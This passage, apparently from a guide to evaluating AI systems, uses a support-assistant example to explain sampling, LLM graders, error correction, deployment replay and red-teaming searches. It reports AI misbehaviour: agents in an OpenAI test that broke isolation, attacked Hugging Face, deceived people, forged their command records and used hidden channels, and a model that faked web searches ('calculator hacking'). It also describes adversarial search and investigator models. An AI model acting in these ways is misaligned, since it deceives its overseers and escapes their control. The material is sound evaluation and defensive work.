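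Suppose the support team receives a report containing 400 claims and checks 60 at random. At ten minutes a claim, this takes ten hours instead of 67. If all 60 are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 5% by the rule of three, so as many as 20 of the 400 could be wrong. This may be good enough for a background summary. But if the report contains only one wrong claim, the sample has a 15% chance of including it. The team would have to check 380 claims to have a 95% chance of catching it.

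Because claims also differ in importance, the team should check every claim that the report's main recommendation depends on and a random sample of the rest. This method still misses anything the report leaves out, as all eleven of Litvak's reviewers did. To find omissions, someone has to list what the report should cover before reading it.

### When code passes its tests

Most generated code comes with tests rather than proofs, and the tests can be too weak. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 changes by coding agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source software. Of these, 18.6% failed a stricter set of tests.

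Code can also pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents for the same benchmark, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know which changes came from an AI, and they approved only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore scored the agents relative to that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. On this measure, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

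Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so "half" doesn't measure how many were faulty. The 68% also has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which METR's error bars leave out. Human developers normally revise their work after a review, but the agents had no chance to. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may do better. Even so, the study gives a team good reason not to treat a passed test suite as approval, especially since the changes were small, with the human versions altering only about 17 lines on average.

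### Whether the checked claim is the right one

A program that never paid a refund would satisfy the theorem about the refund program, just as an assistant that refused every refund would pass the tests on names and dates. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the theorem is true. But the team forgot to state that customers who return goods in time must get their money back.

Mathematicians face the same gap between what they mean and what they have formalised. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examined a collection of ten results and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in the main ones. However, it cautions that the computer-checked versions prove "the encoded propositions" and do not imply that human reviewers have reconstructed every proof in the accompanying text. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adds a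 preliminary check that a proof addresses the assigned problem.

AI graders are not yet reliable at this comparison. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a language model judged code that accompanied answers to research-level problems, some of it in Lean and some for computer algebra programs. With a purpose-built procedure, its agreement with human evaluators rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

A check can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks are often based on one particular fix and can reject other valid solutions. Shen and colleagues found that for 32 of their 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour the failing test checked. Without those 32, they could no longer show that more effort made the reviewers more accurate.

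The theorem about the refund program is at least short enough for the owner of the refund policy to read in full. The owner can decide whether day 30 counts and whether the count starts at dispatch or delivery. The team can also write a few deliberately wrong programs, such as one that always refuses and one that counts from the order date, and confirm that the theorem is false for each. If the theorem holds for the program that always refuses, the team has to strengthen it before asking the agent for a proof.

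## Grading large samples automatically

The proof about the refund program doesn't cover what the assistant promises customers, and reading one month of its conversations would take people 50,000 hours. Instead, the team can use a grader, a program that labels every conversation as a failure or not. The grader is usually a language model with written instructions. Some of its labels are wrong, so the team must measure its error rate before relying on the failure counts.

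### Building and testing a grader

Suppose the team wants to count late refund promises. It gives a language model the rule its readers wrote, the order record for each conversation and a few labelled examples, including borderline ones. The team tries this grader on conversations that people have already labelled, studies the disagreements and rewords the instructions. Because the wording is now fitted to those conversations, the team measures the grader's accuracy on a second hand-labelled set, held out until the instructions are final.

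Suppose the held-out set contains 100 late promises and 400 acceptable conversations. The grader flags 90 of the 100, a sensitivity of 90%, and passes 396 of the 400, a specificity of 99%. The team then runs the grader, unchanged, on all of the month's conversations.

The acceptable conversations in the held-out set should be drawn at random from normal traffic. Otherwise, the measured specificity will be for a different mix of conversations. Late promises may be too rare to collect at random, so the team will take them from complaints and keyword searches. Promises found this way are probably also easier for the grader to recognise, so its true sensitivity may be below 90%.

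People should label the held-out set without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to judge whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, but its labelling form showed the model's verdict, which may have swayed the labellers towards it. The judge made 24 errors, eight in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly cancelled, so its overall rate was wrong by only four percentage points, and comparing only the overall rates would have made the judge seem more accurate than it was.

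A grader is also useless if nobody acts on its output. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an assistant that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the assistant's automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human review found 23 distinct defects. A language model also scored conversations, but only for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or the confirmation step, and the model filed 113 of them under brand voice. The scores had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. The title's "one in five" therefore mostly reflects how the company had connected the parts of the system, since the language model had picked up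 much more.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 really contains a late promise. Over a month, the grader's labels would look like this:

| | Late promise | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Passed | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are actual late promises. Acceptable conversations outnumber late promises by 999 to one, so the 1% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the 90% of late promises that are caught. If the team reported the flagged rate as the failure rate, it would report about eleven times the true rate.

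The grader is still very good at finding examples. Readers who check 300 random flags, which takes 15 hours, can expect to find about 25 late promises, whereas they would most likely find none in 300 random conversations. They can also use the check to estimate how many late promises were flagged, without relying on the grader's specificity. If 25 of the 300 flags are correct, the share of all flags that are correct is probably between 6% and 12%, so the flagged conversations probably contain between about 620 and 1,310 late promises.

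That estimate leaves out the promises the grader missed. To look for those, someone must read conversations the grader passed. By the rule of three, they would have to read 30,000 without finding a late promise to show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains one.

### Correcting the flagged rate

The team can try to work back from the flagged rate to the true one. Flags come from failures that the grader catches and from acceptable conversations that it wrongly flags:

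flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests in medicine. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same short derivation. For the late promises, it gives

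(0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%,

which is exactly right, but only because the calculation uses the exact specificity. The team has an estimate from four errors in 400 conversations, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 97.5% to 99.6%. The flagged rate stays at 1.089% in every row of this table.

| Specificity the team assumes | Corrected failure rate | Late promises a month |
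|---|---|---|
| 97.5% | below zero | impossible |
| 98.9% | below zero | impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 99.1% | 0.21% | 2,100 |
| 99.6% | 0.77% | 7,700 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Sensitivity matters much less. If the team assumed 80% instead of 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Correcting for an automatic grader's errors can give unreliable results when the hand-labelled sample is small or leaves out some kinds of cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue rested on three labels, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects the output of a model that judged 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments for similarity. The model correctly rejected 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs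 in the hand-labelled set, so the share of dissimilar pairs that it wrongly matched overall could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The set also contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so applying the correction to such pairs relied on an untested assumption.

Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. In the terms used here, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

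[f(1 − f)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²,

where f is the flagged rate among n graded conversations, p the true rate, s the sensitivity, c the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of hand-labelled failures and acceptable conversations. Grading more conversations shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, p² is tiny and (1 − p)² is close to one, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues accordingly suggest measuring both error rates on a small pilot set and then dividing the remaining labels unevenly. For late promises, the best division would be about 330 acceptable conversations for every failure.

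Even with the best division, correcting the grader's results in this example would be less precise than ignoring the grader and counting failures by hand. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, the team would need about 38,000 hand-labelled acceptable conversations, which would take 1,900 hours to read. If readers instead counted the late promises in 38,000 random conversations, they would find about 38 and know the failure rate to within about 0.03 points.

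The correction works well for common failures. Suppose that 20% of conversations leave the customer's question unanswered, and that a grader for this failure has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The grader flags 22% of conversations, which the formula corrects to 20%. If the specificity were really 94%, the corrected figure would be 19%, a difference too small to change most decisions.

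The same arithmetic applies when the team only wants to show that failures are below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on failures into a limit on flags. For a limit of 0.1%, the late-promise grader may flag at most 1% + 89% × 0.1% = 1.089% of conversations. But it would flag 1% even if the assistant never made a late promise, so the decision depends on a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points. If a grader flags nothing, as the coffee brand's gate did, its flag rate provides no information about failures for the correction to use.

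The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs equally often. A small denominator magnifies every other error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the denominator can also differ between the systems being graded. For one grader, it was 0.53 on one model's answers to biology questions but only 0.18 on another's. Applying a single calibration to both models on these questions could make the more accurate one look clearly worse. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, provided that the grader's two error rates stay the same. When the support team replaces the model behind the assistant, it should therefore measure the grader's error rates again on the new model's replies.

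### Combining hand labels with grader labels

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) averages a large number of automatic predictions, then corrects that average by the predictions' average error on a small hand-labelled sample. This avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately.

Suppose the team returns to its 300 random conversations, 60 of which left the customer's question unanswered. The grader flags 66 of the 300, made up of 54 failures and 12 acceptable conversations, so its rate is two percentage points too high. Over the full million, it flags 22.5%. The estimate is then

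22.5% − (22% − 20%) = 20.5%.

The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(v/n + w/N), where v is the variance of the difference between the grader's labels and the readers', n is 300, w is the variance of the grader's labels and N is a million. The second term is negligible. The two sets of labels differ on only 18 of the 300 conversations, so v is about 0.06 and the margin is 2.8 points. The readers' labels alone gave a margin of 4.5 points, and the readers would have had to label about 800 conversations to get the margin down to 2.8.

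The method's interval stays valid however bad the grader is, though a bad grader makes it wider. The basic method requires the hand-labelled conversations to come from the same distribution as the rest, so the team can't use conversations selected because customers complained about them.

For late promises, the gain almost vanishes. The grader is wrong about roughly 1% of conversations, ten times as many as contain a late promise, so using its labels at full strength would make the margin about three times as wide as using the readers' labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the grader's labels an adjustable weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the resulting estimate as

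λ × (grader's average on the unlabelled set) + average of (hand label − λ × grader's label) on the labelled set.

Setting λ to 0 gives the readers' own estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. For late promises, the best λ is about 0.08, and using the million graded conversations then reduces the team's reading by about 7%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can cut the number of hand labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. The limit applies to late promises, which the assistant avoids in 99.9% of conversations but the grader labels correctly in only 99%. It does not apply to unanswered questions, where the grader is right 94% of the time and the assistant 80%. A better assistant is therefore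 harder to measure this way, because the grader has to improve along with it.

### Searching and grouping transcripts

If a team doesn't yet know what rule to give a grader, it can use other tools to explore transcripts in bulk. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets a user describe a behaviour in ordinary language, such as "the agent ignored an error message". A language model then finds matching passages in the transcripts, and Docent can group them by theme.

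Anthropic's Clio shows what people use an assistant for without analysts reading private conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and the model names the groups and arranges them into a hierarchy. To protect privacy, Clio leaves out groups that contain too few people or conversations. It is good for noticing a sudden wave of questions about a product recall, but it would probably not show a failure that affects five customers.

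METR used similar methods on a much larger problem. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test exchanged messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI, so they delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000.

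The investigators ran twelve sweeps over all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. In each sweep, a model read the transcripts in sections short enough to fit in its context window. For each section, it listed the relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context and wrote up the findings. The investigators then read selected passages themselves.

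METR also checked whether the collection of transcripts was complete. An agent took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the author of each. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author or source for six more. METR concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity. One miss in 100 is consistent with up to 4.7% missing, so the sample only just supports "over 95%".

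The sweeps missed some cases. An early sweep for deception missed agents forging the records of their own commands. After METR added a sweep for tampering, follow-up work found at least 96 successful cases. The sweep for deleted messages revealed a communication channel that the sweep for hidden communication had missed. METR also merged two kinds of cheating because a classifier could not reliably separate them, which is better than reporting them separately with unreliable labels.

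The investigators spot-checked GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis but had to trust much of it. The analysis often described events from the point of view of the agent involved. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Some of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but could not rule them out. Using a model to reconstruct events was justified because three people could not have read the material in six days, but its counts are less certain than those of a calibrated grader.

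### Replaying real conversations with a new model

All these methods need transcripts of the system at work. If the support team wants to replace the model behind the assistant, it would like to know the new model's failure rate before any customer uses it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to do this at OpenAI:

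1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that looks for kinds of misbehaviour nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions of a grader for each kind, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real traffic and compare.

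The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from harassment and sexual content to lying about tool use. The main test was the release of GPT-5.4. The researchers made their final forecasts for it after the release, because they had improved the method, but froze them before looking at the results. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

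Replayed conversations also look like real use, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the conventional test cases.

#### How good the forecasts were

The simplest question is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with "challenging prompts", a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They considered only categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. In the categories that both methods covered, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time and the challenging prompts 54%. Across all tracked categories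 that changed this much, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

The simulation predicted 12 of 13 cases correctly (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model scored zero and the test therefore made no prediction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts in 7. The simulation's advantage is probably real, since the challenging prompts also missed the one case it got wrong, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

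The forecast rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any method that gets this ordering roughly right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

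The simulation failed the researchers' preregistered direct test of that comparison. It beat the previous release's rates in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most want to know about these categories, but nobody can identify them before the release.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic with GPT-5.4 itself. Any mismatch with the real rates had to come from differences between the replay and the real service, which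 they found caused most of the large errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5.

The method did better at discovery. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so it is weak evidence of how often such audits miss something.

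#### The detection floor and public data

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Misbehaviour has to be more common than that for an audit to discover it as a new kind. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour occurring in more than about one in 35,000 cases. They assumed that there are at most ten new kinds, and that the audit never misses one with at least ten examples in the sample. Rarer failures need methods that can estimate how often they occur even when none appear in the sample.

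Outsiders have no access to ChatGPT's traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 conversations with each of three models. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which failures are common, but should not rely on it to choose between two similar models.

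### Is coverage a matter of sample size and auditing?

Williams and colleagues argue that replaying representative conversations largely turns coverage into "a sample-size problem" and "an auditing problem". A large enough random sample will include the situations in which a model might fail, so testers have to notice the failures but don't have to imagine every situation beforehand. OpenAI adds that coverage then improves with computing power instead of manual effort.

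Replaying conversations improves on a test set that staff made up before launch because it includes cases nobody thought of. If one conversation in 8,000 involves a gift order paid partly by voucher and sent abroad, a replay of 700,000 conversations will include about 88 of them. But a failure ten times as rare needs ten times as many replays to appear as often.

Auditing the graders is the harder part. GPT-5.4's measured rate for extremism was 4.6 per 100,000 replies. A grader with a specificity of 99.99% would wrongly flag ten per 100,000, more than twice the measured rate. Measuring such a rate properly requires a grader with even higher specificity, and confirming that specificity would take hundreds of thousands of hand labels. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, and the researchers acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. Because they used the same graders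 before and after each release, the forecast and observed rates include the same kinds of false flag and miss the same kinds of failure. The match between the two rates therefore shows that the replay resembled real use, but not that either rate was accurate.

The graders for misaligned behaviour also read the model's written reasoning. Fabricating facts, for example, counts only if the reasoning indicates that the model knew they were untrue. If future models reason less openly, these graders will catch fewer cases, and the measured rates will fall even if behaviour doesn't improve.

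The claim also leaves out how faithful the replay is, and unfaithful replay caused the largest errors in the study. More conversations would have made the figure for calculator hacking more precise, but it would still have been wrong. Faithful replay is harder when a model can act. If the support team replays a request from March, the assistant must see the order record as it was in March, and it must not issue a real refund. In a separate experiment with 120,000 records of coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the responses of the agents' tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real record out of a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, after the researchers gave the imitator the original record, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services.

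Old conversations may not represent new ones either. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. Each replay also covers only one reply, so it can't show how customers would respond to the new model or where the conversation would go next. Longer replays brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they might help if a new model persuades customers to ask for different things.

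### Errors shared by the grader and the system

If the assistant and the grader both count the 30 days from dispatch, the grader will pass every late promise that results. Similar models are likely to share such errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they are more accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. OpenAI's simulation used GPT-5 to grade other models in the GPT-5 series, so the grader may have shared their errors.

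Shared errors also limit what a second grader can add. Suppose the team sends the 10,890 flagged conversations to a second grader with the same sensitivity and specificity. If its errors were independent of the first grader's, it would confirm 810 real late promises and about 100 false ones, so 89% of the remaining flags would be real. If it made the same errors as the first grader, it would confirm every flag, and the share of real ones would stay at 8%.

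A second judge may repeat the first judge's errors even if it is a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models as judges that score against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when told to avoid its known tendency to read rules too literally. Both types tended to give lower marks than the human raters. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the raters, and the data were not sufficient to separate the possible causes.

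Hand labels can expose an error that the assistant and the grader share, provided that the human readers don't make it too and the held-out set contains examples of it. A keyword search may not find any, so the team should keep reading a small random sample of passed conversations, with the order records open. It can also give the grader information that the assistant lacks. For example, if an ordinary program calculates the days since delivery and passes the result to the grader, the grader no longer has to interpret the rule about dates.

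### Uses with no past traffic

OpenAI's replay left out business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with an attached file. Replaying more conversations would not have tested those uses directly. A new product has no past traffic to replay, and neither does a new ability in an existing product. If the support assistant gains the ability to change delivery addresses, last month's customers will not have asked it to do that, so a replay will rarely test whether it would send a parcel to a thief. Williams and colleagues also warn against relying on their results when a model's abilities change sharply.

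Before the assistant's first launch, the team could replay the openings of chats between customers and human staff. Customers write differently to a machine, so the resulting rates would be rough. The team could also run a limited launch in which staff approve each reply before it goes out. This would carry little risk and produce real traffic for calibrating the team's graders. Neither approach is likely to include a customer who spends a week trying to trick the assistant, so the team has to construct inputs itself to test how the assistant handles one.

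## Searching for inputs that cause failure

A customer who spends a week trying to trick the assistant is searching for an input that makes it fail. The team can run a similar search before launch, with a program doing most of the trying. If q(x) is again the probability that the assistant fails on input x, the task is to

maximise q(x) over all inputs x that are realistic enough to matter.

Without the realism condition, a search often returns strings of random characters or situations that no customer will ever be in. The condition should be stricter if the team is worried about accidental failures, which matter when an ordinary customer might trigger them, and looser if it is worried about fraudsters, who will type anything that works.

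The program can't observe q(x) directly, so it sends x to the assistant and has a grader or a property check score the reply. In an earlier example, the assistant failed only after one particular sequence of six moves, with ten possible moves at each turn. If the program gets only a pass or fail for each whole sequence, it may have to try all million of them. But if the score also rises a little after each right move, perhaps because the replies come closer to promising a refund, the program can try the ten opening moves, keep the best, try ten second moves, and so on, which takes at most 60 tries. This works only if the right move scores highest at each turn. If the right opening move makes the assistant more cautious at first, the program will discard it.

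### Methods that need only inputs and outputs

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or randomly altered inputs. Barton Miller and colleagues sent random characters to utility programs on several Unix systems and reported in 1990 that between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung. A crash is easy to recognise, so they needed no other oracle. The support assistant will rarely crash, so the team would have to combine fuzzing with property checks on refunds and addresses.

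Coverage-guided fuzzing also requires a way to record which branches of the code each input runs. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch and makes further changes to it. Suppose a program crashes only when the first four bytes of a file have particular values. A random file has one chance in 4.3 billion of having them. If the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte reaches a new branch, and a fuzzer that tries every value in turn needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

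A neural network runs the same code on every input, so branch coverage is uninformative. Some researchers have instead used neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test has strongly activated. Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that raising neuron coverage did not make test sets better at exposing faults. For an assistant that can act, the team could instead measure something it cares about by recording which combinations of actions the tests have triggered, such as a refund followed by a change of address.

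Boundary search looks for the point where a decision changes. The team starts with two requests that differ only in the delivery date. The assistant approves the one with a delivery 1 day ago and refuses the one with a delivery 65 days ago. The program then repeatedly tests the midpoint and discards half of the range, which locates the day the decision changes in six more requests. If the assistant allows 31 days instead of 30, a random date in the range would expose the mistake only one time in 65. The method finds only one change, so it will miss a second one if the assistant also refuses some requests at ten days. The program should repeat each request near the boundary because the decision may vary between runs.

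The team can also fit a simple model to the assistant's decisions and check the model against the refund policy. For example, it could send the assistant 5,000 generated requests and fit a decision tree, which predicts each decision using a short series of yes-or-no questions. A person can read a tree with twenty branches, and a program can compare every branch with the policy. If a branch conflicts with the policy, such as by approving gift orders for up to 45 days, the team then tests the real assistant on those requests. A tree that matches the policy is weak evidence that the assistant follows it, because even if the tree predicts 98% of decisions correctly, the failures may all be in the other 2%.

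### Methods that need a simulator or the weights

Adaptive stress testing was first aimed at aircraft. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues described it in 2015 as a way to test a collision-avoidance system for airliners. At each step of a simulated flight, a program chooses a disturbance, such as a pilot's manoeuvre or a sensor error, and it learns by reinforcement which choices lead to a collision. In simplified form, its reward for a whole flight is

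Σ log P(dₜ) − c × (closest distance between the aircraft),

where P(dₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t and c is a large constant. The second term provides the partial score, because a near miss earns more than a wide one. The first term keeps the search realistic. One sensor error big enough to cause a collision might have a probability of one in a billion, while six modest errors in a row, each with a probability of one in ten, have a joint probability of one in a million. The program will prefer the six modest errors because they are a thousand times as likely. Its answer is only as good as the simulator's probabilities.

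For the support assistant, the simulator would be a language model that plays the customer, and P would be the probability that a real customer sends a given message. The team could estimate P from its logs, but not for customers who set out to deceive.

Gradient search requires the system's weights. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 colour values. A tester who changed them one at a time to find out how each affects a classifier's score would have to run the classifier 196,608 times. With the weights, the tester can calculate all of these effects together, using about as much computation as a few runs. The search then moves every value slightly in the direction that makes an error more likely, keeps each change too small for a person to notice, and repeats. If each change shifts the score by only 0.00001, all of them together would shift it by almost 2.

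A program can't change text by tiny amounts, as it can a pixel's brightness, because it must replace one whole token with another. Gradient methods adapted to text often produce gibberish, which a customer is unlikely to send by accident.

### Investigator models

An investigator is a language model that developers train to write inputs for another model, the target. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, started with the case where the tester wants the target to produce an exact piece of text y. The investigator reads y and writes a prompt x, and training tries to maximise

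average of log m(y | x) + β₁ × H + β₂ × average of log m(x),

where m is the probability that the target gives to a piece of text. The first term is high when the prompt makes y likely. H, the entropy, is high when the investigator writes many different prompts. The last term is high when the prompt itself reads like natural text, so it serves as the realism condition. The two constants set how much variety and fluency count.

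Training relies on the fact that it is easy to get a model's output from a prompt but hard to find a prompt that produces a given output. Li and colleagues first collected a million pieces of ordinary text with the target's continuations, and trained the investigator to predict each text from its continuation. The predicted texts were on the right subject but often didn't lead the target to produce y. Li and colleagues then had the investigator generate several prompts for each y, and trained it towards those that made y more likely.

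As a side effect of the second stage, some investigators learned mostly to ask the target to repeat the wanted text. This works, but the tester learns nothing from it. Measured variety fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Li and colleagues therefore ran further rounds that penalised any prompt an investigator from an earlier round would probably have written. Together, the investigators from four rounds had a variety of 1.43, and their best prompts worked better than the best from either earlier stage.

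Testers are usually looking for a kind of behaviour rather than exact wording. One model therefore writes a reply that fits a description of the behaviour, and an investigator then searches for a prompt that produces that reply. Li and colleagues' investigators succeeded for 85% of 3,600 false answers based on common misconceptions and 81% of 3,804 abnormal behaviours described in a psychiatric manual.

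These figures count a success if at least one of 25 prompts worked. If all targets were equally hard and the tries were independent, a 7% success rate per prompt would be enough to reach 85%. The first training stage alone had reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added little here. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was both the model being tested and the judge, and some successes are debatable. One supposed hallucination came in reply to a prompt that reads like vampire fiction, so the model may have been continuing the story.

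### The propensity bound

A search that scores sampled replies works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in one reply out of 10,000 to one prompt and in one out of a million to another. A program that samples 100 replies to each will almost certainly see no failures, so its scores won't show that the first prompt causes failures 100 times as often. Schwettmann explains that Transluce, the research organisation behind Docent, dealt with this by sampling from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward. Neil Chowdhury and other Transluce researchers published the result in 2025 as the propensity bound, a lower limit on how often, and how strongly, a model's replies meet a description written in ordinary language.

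The proposal model writes replies that do break the rule. The target doesn't have to write them. The program only calculates how probable they would have been, which requires access to the target's probabilities. For a given prompt x, let m(y) be the probability that the target writes reply y, g(y) the grader's score between 0 and 1, and k(y) the probability that the proposal model writes y. The failure probability is then

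q(x) = Σ m(y) · g(y) = Σ k(y) · [m(y) · g(y) / k(y)],

provided the proposal model can write every failing reply. The second sum is the average of the bracket over the proposal model's replies. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so by a standard argument

log q(x) ≥ average of [log m(y) + log g(y) − log k(y)].

Suppose only three replies would break the rule, and the assistant would write them with probabilities of 6, 3 and 1 in 100,000. The true failure probability is then 10 in 100,000. If the proposal model writes each of the three a third of the time, the bound is 7.9 in 100,000. If it writes only the first reply, the bound is 6 in 100,000. If it writes them in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, the bound is exactly 10 in 100,000. A better proposal model raises the bound towards the true value but never past it. However, the program estimates the average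 from a limited number of replies, so an individual estimate can still be too high.

A high bound shows that the prompt is dangerous if the grader is right, but a low bound may only mean that the proposal model is poor. The bound also applies to one prompt or set of prompts, so the team can't use it to estimate how many customers will send anything similar.

According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the Transluce researchers used the bound to guide investigators that wrote realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The investigators found previously unknown behaviour, such as models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

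Newer models still have such failures. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. In one search, the researchers gradually altered prompts using information from inside the model, and in another they generated and tested prompts in bulk. Some behaviours were mild, such as inventing a name for the user, and others could be fatal, such as encouraging suicide. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and the researchers don't know why. They sampled many replies for each pattern to estimate how often it occurs, and the rates ranged from 1% to nearly 100%.

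### Auditing agents: Petri and Bloom

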